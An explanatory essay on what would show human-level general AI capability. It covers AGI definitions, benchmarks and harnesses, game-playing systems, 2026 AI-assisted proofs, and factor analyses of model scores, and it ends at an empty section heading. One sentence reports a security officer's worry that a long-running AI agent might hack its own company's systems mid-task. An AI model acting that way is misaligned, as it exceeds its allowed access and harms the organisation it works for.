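# Artificial general intelligence and the "virtual human" claim: what would show human-level general capability

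## What is being claimed when an AI system is called a virtual human?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with the breadth and level of ability of a human. Researchers disagree about which humans to compare it with, which tasks to count, and whether to include physical work. The virtual human claim is the related, more practical idea that an AI system can, or soon will, take a person's place across the range of what that person does, not only on set tasks. This claim goes by several names.

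Jason Clinton, chief information security officer at the AI company Anthropic, expected "virtual employees" on corporate networks within a year, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns fully AI employees are a year away* (2025). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher turned investor, had already predicted the "drop-in remote worker" in a 165-page essay, which Axios summarized in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). In September 2026, OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Fried's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

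These claims differ slightly. Clinton contrasted virtual employees with today's agents, AI systems that take actions on a computer towards a goal someone has given them. An agent typically has one programmable task, such as responding to phishing alerts. A virtual employee would have its own memories, a role in the company, an account and a password, and far more autonomy. (Lassiter and Bent (2026) note in *Defining AI Agents* that "agent" can cover a system that calls a software tool, one that pursues a multi-step objective alone, and one that adapts its behaviour over time.) A drop-in remote worker would substitute for someone who does their whole job through a computer. AGI describes a system's range of ability and isn't tied to a particular job. A company could therefore give a bookkeeping program a login and a job title without the program being general, and a system with a wide range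 of abilities might still make a poor employee.

### The basic terms

A narrow system is competent only at the tasks, or kinds of task, its makers built or trained it to do. The usual example is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces the popularity of the term AGI to researchers around 2000 who thought projects like Deep Blue had drawn their field away from its original goal of broadly capable machines.

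Generality is how wide a range of tasks a system can do or learn to do, including tasks its makers did not prepare it for. It is separate from how well the system does them. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* describes a pocket calculator as superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models as barely articulate but general.

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on numerical settings that developers adjust by training it on examples. They first train it to predict the next word in a passage of text, then to follow instructions and solve problems. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that predicting words is a special task because doing it well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar.

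A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare AI systems. A model's score can depend heavily on the harness, the software that controls what the model sees, remembers and can do during the test. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar, game-like environments that come without instructions, the same model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that preserved its reasoning from one move to the next and 62.7 per cent with one that discarded the reasoning after every move (Business Standard, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*). *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless recommends testing the whole system, since that is what people will use, but concedes that this is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent on picking up a calculator.

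### Three ways to define AGI

Mark Gubrud was the first to use the term "artificial general intelligence", in 1997, and Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001. People have since defined it in many ways, and three kinds of definition matter most for the virtual human claim.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Such a system has to work without someone directing each step, and it has to do better than people, not just as well. The definition is attractive because it measures AGI by economic value, but it leaves open whether "most" refers to the number of tasks or to their worth in money, and which humans the system must beat. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) adds two objections. Some abilities that people associate with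 intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price. And a system might be capable of valuable work that law or custom keeps it from doing, so an economic measure can miss that capability. OpenAI's newer statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), keeps the mission of making AGI benefit humanity but doesn't define AGI.

Morris and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, wanted a scale rather than a single threshold. They reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI, then sorted systems on a grid with rows for performance (depth) and two columns for generality (breadth). The examples below are theirs, from 2023.

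| Level | Comparison with people | Narrow: a clearly scoped set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | computing that relies on human workers |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | not yet achieved |
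| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | not yet achieved |
| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | not yet achieved |
| 5, Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | not yet achieved |

The grid's percentiles refer to people who have the skill in question, so a model's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. To be rated at a given level, a general system must reach it on most cognitive tasks, however well it does on a few. In 2023, ChatGPT wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but Morris and colleagues judged it Emerging on most other tasks, including mathematics and tasks requiring factual accuracy, and therefore Emerging overall.

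The grid also puts the rival definitions of AGI on a rough common scale. Morris and colleagues place OpenAI's threshold at about Exceptional AGI, two levels above Competent, which fits most older conceptions. They proposed no benchmark, and left open which tasks should count and what proportion of them a system must master.

There is just as little agreement on which people an AI system should be compared with. Burnell and colleagues, in a later framework from Google DeepMind, replace the skilled adults with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. For trained skills, that is a much lower standard. Few adults can program, so a model could program better than nine in ten of them and still be worse than the typical programmer. This is less of a problem for Burnell and colleagues because they mean to test broad faculties such as memory, attention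 and reasoning, not trades. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the well-educated adult, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). One of the definitions collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires a system to surpass the smartest humans at every cognitive skill.

The last family of definitions is based on learning. The cognitive scientist Murray Shanahan, whom Morris and colleagues quote, described an AI that is not specialised for particular tasks but "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". On this view, a long list of existing skills is not enough, because nobody can prepare a system in advance for everything it will encounter. François Chollet's definition, based on how efficiently a system acquires skills, also belongs to this family. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, made a related objection when he told Musser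 that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire Internet first. Morris and colleagues included part of this view in their grid by counting the learning of new skills among the tasks of a general system.

### One model, several verdicts

Whether GPT-6 Astra counts as AGI depends heavily on the definition. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023, before Astra existed, that the language models of the time were already AGI because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. On the grid of Morris and colleagues, Astra is presumably at least Emerging, as ChatGPT was. It is hard to say whether Astra is Competent or better, because Burnell and colleagues found in March 2026 that existing benchmarks left large gaps in areas such as learning, attention and social cognition.

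It is more doubtful whether Astra meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's own charter. Business Standard reported that Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task, down from 75 for its predecessor, which is progress on autonomy. It scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow of many steps. Neither test compares Astra with workers, so neither can establish that it outperforms them at most valuable work, as the charter requires, and the AutomationBench score makes that look unlikely.

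If AGI means the ability to learn, the evidence for Astra is stronger. Human testers solve essentially all the ARC-AGI-3 environments, and Astra matched them when its reasoning was preserved. But these environments are closed worlds with fixed rules, and learning one falls short of learning a profession. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, does not treat the result as proof of AGI.

A listener learns little from a bare announcement that AGI has arrived. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI "a very poorly defined term" only days before the launch, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra: OpenAI says the AGI era is here*.

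### Does physical work count?

Astra works through a computer, so it would fail any test that requires physical work, whatever harness it used. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, is often credited with the "coffee test", in which a machine enters a stranger's home and makes a pot of coffee. One of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's five tasks for AGI is to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. In 1970, Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon be able to read Shakespeare and grease a car.

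Most definitions of AGI later dropped physical tasks. According to Mitchell in Scientific American, this happened as machines kept struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a human could do sitting at a computer connected to the Internet. If this account is right, the definitions changed because of the state of robotics, not because anyone discovered that intelligence has nothing to do with bodies.

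Morris and colleagues leave physical tasks out because they hold that the ability to perform them makes a system more general but is not a precondition of AGI, whereas learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help are. They also allow that a system may need experience of the physical world to acquire the knowledge that some cognitive tasks require, which would make the two kinds of task hard to separate. A model that had only read about pipes and brackets might make mistakes in desk work, such as judging from a drawing whether a fitter could assemble a part.

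How much it matters to leave out physical work depends on the claim. It makes little difference to the remote-worker claim, since a remote worker by definition does everything through a screen. *AGI: Definitions and Potential Impacts*, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also limits AGI to non-physical work, but requires expert-level performance on the vast majority of that work, including complex projects that last for months. Leaving out physical work matters a great deal to a claim about "most economically valuable work", which on its face includes nursing, building and repair. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include such work, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. A "virtual human" that cannot do physical work could at best substitute for some humans in some jobs.

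### The argument as three inferences

People who call an AI system a virtual human usually cite high test scores or human-like behavior. Concluding from this evidence that the system can stand in for a person takes up to three inferences, and each needs its own support.

One argument, which Aschenbrenner's forecast relies on, infers growing generality from higher scores. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), he reasoned that OpenAI's models had gone in four years from roughly a preschooler's abilities to a smart high-schooler's, that computing power and algorithms were each improving about threefold a year, and that developers were turning chatbots into agents. He therefore expected another jump of the same size and considered AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". The argument depends heavily on the comparison with schoolchildren. A high-schooler who passes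 exams can also do countless things that no exam covers, and readers may assume the same of the model. Chollet's reply is that enough training data can produce skill on a benchmark without any general reasoning ability. Agüera y Arcas would answer that language is unusual training material, because a model that masters it gains an open-ended range of other tasks. They disagree about whether improvement spreads beyond what developers trained for, which rising scores on familiar tasks cannot settle.

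Another unreliable inference is from human-like behaviour to human-level capability. People can easily assume that a system that converses fluently, remembers a colleague's name and signs its messages has a colleague's abilities. The classic example is Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text. Morris and colleagues reject it as a measure of AGI because modern language models pass some forms of it and in practice it often shows how easy people are to fool. Unhuman behaviour is also poor evidence of incapacity. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than any scientist but does not otherwise resemble one.

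Success on set tasks does not establish that a system can do a whole job. In *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (Science News, 2025), David Rein of METR says that passing the bar exam or medical boards gives few guarantees of expert performance in messy, real conditions. Test-setters have mostly given models separate problems with known answers, whereas a person at work often has to find out what the problem is, whether it has a solution, what to do first and when to give up. Clinton's worries about virtual employees also arise from this difference between completing a task and holding a job. He asked who would be responsible if an agent that had been running for a couple of weeks hacked its own company's systems during a task.

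Critics say that talk of virtual humans conflates narrow progress with general capability. Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said of an earlier ARC benchmark, "There's nothing about ARC that's general." This is an objection to an inference, and it may hold for one of the three claims and fail for another. If Agüera y Arcas is right that training on language produces breadth, then it is wrong to call the progress narrow, but Rein's point about jobs is unaffected. If Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, is right that "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," then it is a mistake to look for growing generality in the scores, but an employer can still ask whether a system does the work of the person who used to do it. Even a narrow system might do that work if the job is narrow enough. A model could also be as general as its makers say even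 if the benchmark they cite is poor evidence for it.

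## Why does a hard task solved by a machine say less about general ability than the same task solved by a person?

People judge one another from small samples. An employer who learns that an applicant has proved a difficult theorem will assume that she can also read a contract, find her way to the office and notice when a colleague is upset. The assumption is usually safe, because human mathematicians learned to talk, walk and get on with other people before they proved anything, and psychologists have long found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. A machine can prove the theorem without that background, so its proof is much weaker evidence of what else it can do.

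AI researchers have had several chances to learn this, mostly from games.

### Machines that beat champions

Early AI researchers treated chess as a test of thought. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in 1958 that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have got to the core of human intellectual endeavour. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½ in May 1997, but it had no general intelligence and couldn't even play draughts. It examined up to 200 million positions a second on purpose-built chips and rated them with a formula that its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters. Hofstadter's guess was sensible for people, because a human champion can examine very few positions and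 has to rely on judgement, but he hadn't allowed for a machine winning by a method no person could use.

IBM's next champion, Watson, seemed to have broader abilities. In February 2011 it beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two star contestants on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, whose clues cover almost any subject and rely on puns and allusions. IBM presented it as a system to rival a person's ability to answer questions in ordinary language, and announced within days that it would adapt the technology for doctors. It later described Watson as "a first step into cognitive systems, a new era of computing". But Watson made some strange mistakes, such as answering "Toronto" when a clue asked for an American city. In an earlier round it repeated a wrong answer that Jennings had just given, because it received the clues as text and could not hear the other players. The medical work went badly,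 and the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas shelved a Watson system for advising on cancer treatment after spending about $62 million on it. A quiz clue has one short answer, nearly always the title of a Wikipedia article, whereas a cancer patient's notes are long and incomplete, and the right treatment may be disputed.

Go has far more possible positions than chess, too many to search as Deep Blue did, and players often put good moves down to intuition. So when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, many observers concluded that a machine had acquired intuition, and some called its 37th move in the second game creative. They had more reason to think so than with Deep Blue, because AlphaGo had learned to judge positions from records of human games and then from playing against itself, not from hand-written rules. DeepMind soon used a similar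 method to learn chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well, in a program called AlphaZero. But each game needed its own training run, and the network that had learned Go could not play chess.

Even at Go, programs of this type had an odd weakness. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues found in 2022 and 2023 that KataGo, a stronger program with a similar design, often failed to detect an opponent slowly encircling its stones, a threat that a human professional would have seen coming. Kellin Pelrine, a good amateur, used this tactic to beat KataGo in 14 games out of 15.

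AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the computer war game StarCraft II, shows how much a machine may have practised before it solves a hard task. In matches that DeepMind published in January 2019, it beat two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each, and later that year a new version ranked above 99.8 per cent of the game's ranked players. After imitating human games, each of the January agents had trained on up to 200 years of play. The game came out in 2010, so someone who had played for ten hours every day since then would have had about three and a half years of practice. The January agents could still play only one of the game's three factions, on one map. A person who becomes a champion on three years' practice has shown that they learn fast, which is a good sign for whatever they take up next. AlphaStar's victories didn't show that it learned fast, though DeepMind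 suggested that its methods might help with weather prediction and language, which also involve long sequences.

### The first-step fallacy and Moravec's paradox

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, for decades AI's best-known critic, called the mistake people made in these cases the first-step fallacy, a term he credited to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that all AI work lies along one continuous path to general intelligence, so that any improvement, however small, counts as progress towards it. Dreyfus quoted his brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey does get closer to the moon, but it could never reach it by climbing taller trees.

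Dreyfus's point is about what early success proves, so the path could still be the right one. A critic who uses it against a particular system also has to name the obstacle ahead. Dreyfus proposed common sense, the vast stock of unspoken knowledge that people use in everyday situations.

Melanie Mitchell built on Dreyfus's work in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), which describes four fallacies. One, which Dreyfus had identified, is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. Another is the belief that tasks that are easy or hard for people are also easy or hard for machines. DeepMind's researchers had called Go one of the most challenging domains, and Mitchell asks for whom it is challenging. She cites Gary Marcus, who pointed out that charades, which children play, is much harder for a machine than Go.

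The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. His explanation for this pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, was evolutionary. Natural selection has worked on seeing, moving and handling objects for hundreds of millions of years, so people do these things without noticing how much computation they take. Abstract reasoning is recent, so human brains do it slowly and with effort. If Moravec is right, a task's difficulty for people reflects how poorly evolution prepared them for it, and is a bad guide to how much intelligence a machine would need. There are exceptions, such as face recognition, which people do without effort and computers now also do well.

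Mitchell also warns against "wishful mnemonics", a phrase from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained that programmers would name a routine "UNDERSTAND", for example, and then believe that it understood. IBM's claim that Watson could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds had the same effect on customers, because a person who has read a medical textbook can usually apply it to a patient.

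The remaining fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain. Mitchell draws on psychologists who hold that human thought depends on having a body and emotions, so nobody could extract the intelligence and run it separately. This is the most disputable of the four, because language models have no bodies and have improved a lot since she wrote.

### The inference in numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the difference between the person and the machine precise:

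odds after the feat = odds before the feat × (probability of the feat given general ability ÷ probability of the feat without it)

The quotient in brackets is the likelihood ratio. All the numbers that follow are imaginary.

Suppose an interviewer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a candidate is broadly able, or odds of 1 to 9. The candidate then solves a task that a broadly able person is 1,000 times more likely to solve than anyone else. The odds become 1,000 to 9, so the interviewer should now be about 99 per cent confident. Now suppose an observer thinks there is the same 10 per cent chance that a machine has general ability. A machine with general ability would solve the task with probability 0.9, and one without it, but specially trained for the task, would solve it with probability 0.6. The general machine is only 1.5 times as likely to succeed, so the odds become 1.5 to 9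 and the observer's confidence should rise to about 14 per cent.

The task may be equally hard in both cases. An interviewer can infer a lot from a person's success because few people can do the hard task and little else. Developers weaken that inference for a machine when they choose a target in advance and spend money until their system reaches it. How much weaker it becomes depends on how well special training works. If a specially trained machine would succeed only 9 times in 1,000, the likelihood ratio would be 100, and the observer should end up about 92 per cent confident that the machine has general ability. Much of the argument over any AI success is therefore about how likely the machine would have been to succeed without general ability.

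Weak evidence can also add up. Ten feats with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would raise a 10 per cent probability of general ability to about 86 per cent, if the feats were independent. Success at ten board games would not be independent, because a program that is good at one of them for a narrow reason is probably good at the others for the same reason.

### The mathematics of 2026

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, compared the arrival of AI in his field to Deep Blue's match against Kasparov, according to RMF24's *AI pomogła zbliżyć się do rozwiązania słynnego problemu matematycznego*. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. It was the first well-known problem that a language model had solved, according to Understanding AI's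 *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. By October the company was releasing 706 significant results at once.

On 8 September OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which announced a solution to one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the question is whether the speed of a smooth flow can become infinite in a finite time. An internal OpenAI system produced a proof that it can. About 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and generated roughly 130 billion tokens (fragments of words), according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. At the usual rate of three words to four tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute without pause would need more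 than 700 years to read them all. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step.

NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians it interviewed believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it. The Clay institute wrote on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried", according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. In early December people had still not verified the proof as confidently as the Riemann result below, according to UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, which relays a BBC report. OpenAI's proof also relies on an outside force pushing the fluid. Clay's statement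 of the problem permits this, but the proof leaves open the case with no force. Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed to have settled that case on 20 November. They had not released the numerical data behind a key step, so when Hindustan Times reported the claim, nobody outside the team could fully check it.

On the same day, Alpöge also announced a bigger result, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's language model. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the interesting zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, which would limit how far the prime numbers can deviate from their average spacing. Alpöge released a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper.

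Lean checks only that a proof establishes the statement written in the file, so mathematicians had to confirm that Alpöge's statement was the actual Riemann hypothesis and not an easier related one. They did so within a day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified on 21 November that both the statement and the proof were correct. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 modules and found that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written its checker in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that different versions are unlikely to share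 a bug.

The Riemann hypothesis is therefore about as certain as computers can make it, but human understanding of the proof lags well behind. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that in December no journal had published a readable account of the proof, the Clay institute had not decided whether to award its prize, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard thought nobody yet fully understood the argument.

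### What the proofs add

Few people expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and a panel of forecasters with strong records had put the chance of any further Millennium problem being solved by the end of the year at 10 per cent, according to Understanding AI. But a surprising feat is not necessarily strong evidence of general ability, since it may have been improbable for general and specialised machines alike. The average adult has general ability but no chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis, and a machine with only human-level generality would probably fail too. The proof shows extraordinary mathematical power, which is evidence of general ability only if such power is hard to achieve without it.

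A machine may be able to solve a hard task without having general ability. Mathematics is one of the few fields in which a computer can reject every faulty answer. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out that a model may propose thousands of flawed arguments, but people will accept only arguments that pass the check. There is no equivalent check for a marketing plan.

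People also contributed a good deal to these results. The Clay institute had stated the problems in 2000. Benjamin Antieau of Northwestern University told AFP that OpenAI's system had followed an approach that other mathematicians had been developing for years (DarikNews, *Какво ще правят математиците, ако ИИ сам решава сложни задачи*). Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis and steered towards a simpler version that he already understood, before Claude "far outpaced" him. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" (Off the Kuff, *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*). Understanding AI raises the possibility that models could solve the toughest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

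Claude, however, differs from Deep Blue in that people use it for many kinds of work, whereas IBM's engineers built Deep Blue for chess. According to Anthropic, Claude tried the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026 and only improved a related bound, then offered to write the result up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?* reports that Martin Bridson, the Clay institute's president, told the BBC that people should no longer underestimate the raw intellectual ability of AI systems relative to humans. The breadth of language models is a good reason to take the virtual human claim more seriously than anyone should have in 1997. That breadth shows in the other things the models do, so it would be just as good a reason if the Riemann hypothesis were still open.

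### Musk, LeCun and the self-driving car

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the AI company SpaceXAI, went further, writing that the Riemann proof showed superintelligence had arrived and welcoming the world to the "Singularity", NDTV (2026) reported. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied on 22 November that this was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence", because there was still no "level-5" car, one that can drive itself anywhere a human driver could. Most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, he wrote, while Musk has billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training.

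This argument uses Moravec's paradox, and it has some merit. A claim of generality covers a whole range of tasks, so a clear failure within that range is stronger evidence against the claim than a single success is for it.

NDTV quotes several objections from unnamed users of X. One pointed out that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. That is true, and LeCun's "20 hours" is misleading without it. But those years included no driving, so the learner had to apply what they already knew to a new task, as one would expect of general ability. Another user replied that superhuman self-driving cars already take paying customers. Driverless taxis do exist, but they drive only in areas and conditions that their operators have approved, which is why engineers rate them at level 4. That restriction matters a lot to a claim about generality. A third user compared LeCun to the people who mocked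 ChatGPT in 2024 for miscounting the r's in "strawberry", a failing that later models overcame. Later systems may also achieve level-5 driving, but this is a forecast, and Musk was making a claim about the present.

LeCun was comparing different machines, which may be the larger problem, but none of them raised it. Claude does not drive Teslas, so the limits of driving software are not direct evidence of Claude's. A blind mathematician can't drive either, and nobody thinks her less intelligent for it. LeCun's reply is a valid objection to the word "superintelligence" and to any claim that includes physical work, but it doesn't settle whether Claude could do everything an office worker does.

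### When is it fair to move the goalposts?

The strawberry remark is a version of an old complaint that sceptics stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence as soon as a machine has it. Researchers call this habit the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler defined intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. Mathematics is a recent example. Mint's *AI's mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory* reports that in 2000 the mathematician Alain Connes called the Millennium problems "totally inaccessible to computers". After the Riemann announcement, another mathematician, Eugenia Cheng, argued that the AI-generated proof was not maths at all and likened it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest in the name of mountaineering, according to The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*.

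Connes's prediction failed, and anyone who agreed with him should admit that before proposing another test. Cheng's helicopter comparison is better as a point about inference than about mathematics. The theorem is proved, but the proof isn't evidence that the machine has the abilities a person would have needed to find it, just as reaching a summit by helicopter isn't evidence that the pilot can climb.

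Dropping a test after a machine passes it is justified when the machine's success shows that the test never required the ability it was meant to measure. People proposed chess as a test because they believed that nothing could play it well without general intelligence. Deep Blue did, so giving up the test was the right response. In terms of Bayes' rule, they had assigned a near-zero probability to a system without general ability becoming a chess champion, and had to raise it. Sceptics can justify the same revision for mathematics by explaining how a system could prove such theorems without general ability, or by showing that the same system fails at ordinary tasks within its reach, but not by disappointment with the proof alone.

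Enthusiasts change the standard too. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which popularized the term, reserves it for an intellect that greatly exceeds people's in virtually every field, but Musk applied it because of a result in one. The fairest way to prevent both habits is to name the test, and what passing it would show, before any machine has passed. LeCun named a test in advance, a level-5 self-driving car, but didn't say what he would conclude if somebody built one.

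## Are today's language models still narrow systems?

The chess computer Deep Blue could not play draughts, but a single language model can write a program, translate a letter, draft a contract and help to prove a theorem, without its developers having built a separate system for each job. "Narrow" seems a poor description of a program that can attempt most of what an office worker might type into it. This is the best objection to the claim that AI companies mistake improvements in narrow systems for progress towards general intelligence.

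The objection refutes the view that a language model is just a bigger Deep Blue, but it doesn't explain how the model came to be so broad. The model might have one ability that it applies to everything, or it might have thousands of separate skills, each of which its developers had to train. Users may not notice the difference until they ask for something that training didn't cover. Researchers have used a method that psychologists devised for people to look for evidence of a single ability.

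### How to extract a common factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single quantity he called general intelligence, or g, explains why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

To look for something similar in language models, researchers start with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescale each column to the same average and spread, then calculate the correlation between each pair of benchmarks (1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they are unrelated). Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the columns that captures the most variation between models. This sum is the common factor, and its share of the total variation shows how closely the scores move together.

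The share depends on the number of tests as well as on the correlations. If K tests all correlate with one another at r, then

share captured by the common factor = (1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K

When the first principal component explains a high share of the variance in test scores, the result is less impressive if it comes from a short list of benchmarks. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the share is 60 per cent for five tests and 51 per cent for fifty. Even five uncorrelated tests give 20 per cent.

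In people, the common factor, g, typically captures 40 to 60 per cent of the variation, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. It also predicts job performance, educational attainment and health. Independently designed test batteries yield nearly the same g. Psychologists still disagree about what g is. Some regard it as a real capacity, such as the brain's processing speed. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the same pattern would appear if each test drew on many small abilities and any two tests happened to share some of them. On his view, g sums up a person's scores without causing them.

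A common factor in models needs to be interpreted even more cautiously. It describes only the models and benchmarks in the table, so if no benchmark tests whether a model can calm a furious customer, failures at that can't affect the result. It also doesn't measure how many things a system can do. Programs that played only chess, draughts and Go could have a very strong common factor if the better ones were better at all three.

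### What the studies found

For *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute collected the scores of 39 models, released between 2019 and 2025, on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the possible scores were missing. Only 19 models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programming tasks and graduate-level science. Among those 19, the common factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in scores.

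Some of that was progress over time. Newer models are better at nearly everything because developers build them to be, so a table that mixes old and new models will show strong correlations whatever the cause. Krakauer therefore fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and analysed only how far each model lay above or below it. The share fell to 77 per cent, which still indicates a strong factor. A factor that large almost never appeared when he shuffled the scores at random.

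The evidence for the "fall" in his title is weaker. On the same five benchmarks, the share fell from 92 per cent among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77 per cent among those released in the following six months, but each group contained only seven models. Krakauer attributes the decline to specialisation, as some developers concentrated on code and others on long chains of reasoning. Another possible cause is that the best models were nearing full marks on the older benchmarks, which narrows the differences between their scores and can by itself weaken the correlations. For models released after September 2024, the share was 64 per cent on four benchmarks, with signs of a second factor. However, only four models had the necessary scores, and Krakauer acknowledges that this is too few to confirm a second factor.

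He also reports that skills such as knowledge and programming seem to trade off against each other once he removes the common factor. Much of this pattern follows from the arithmetic of removing it. When five scores contribute almost equally to a common factor, the remainders after subtracting it must add up to nearly zero. They should therefore correlate at about −0.25 on average, whether or not any skills compete, and Krakauer's average was −0.24.

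Ilić and Gignac (2023) used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. By Krakauer's account, they analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found that a common factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation in scores, but they preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence. Psychologists distinguish crystallised ability (accumulated knowledge and skill) from fluid ability (used on unfamiliar problems), and Ilić and Gignac found little evidence of the fluid kind.

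Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 cognitive tasks and found separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling, rather than a single general factor. The number of factors depends partly on which models and tasks a researcher includes, so it isn't surprising that the studies disagree. None of them covers the models of 2026.

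### Why scores can rise together without a single ability

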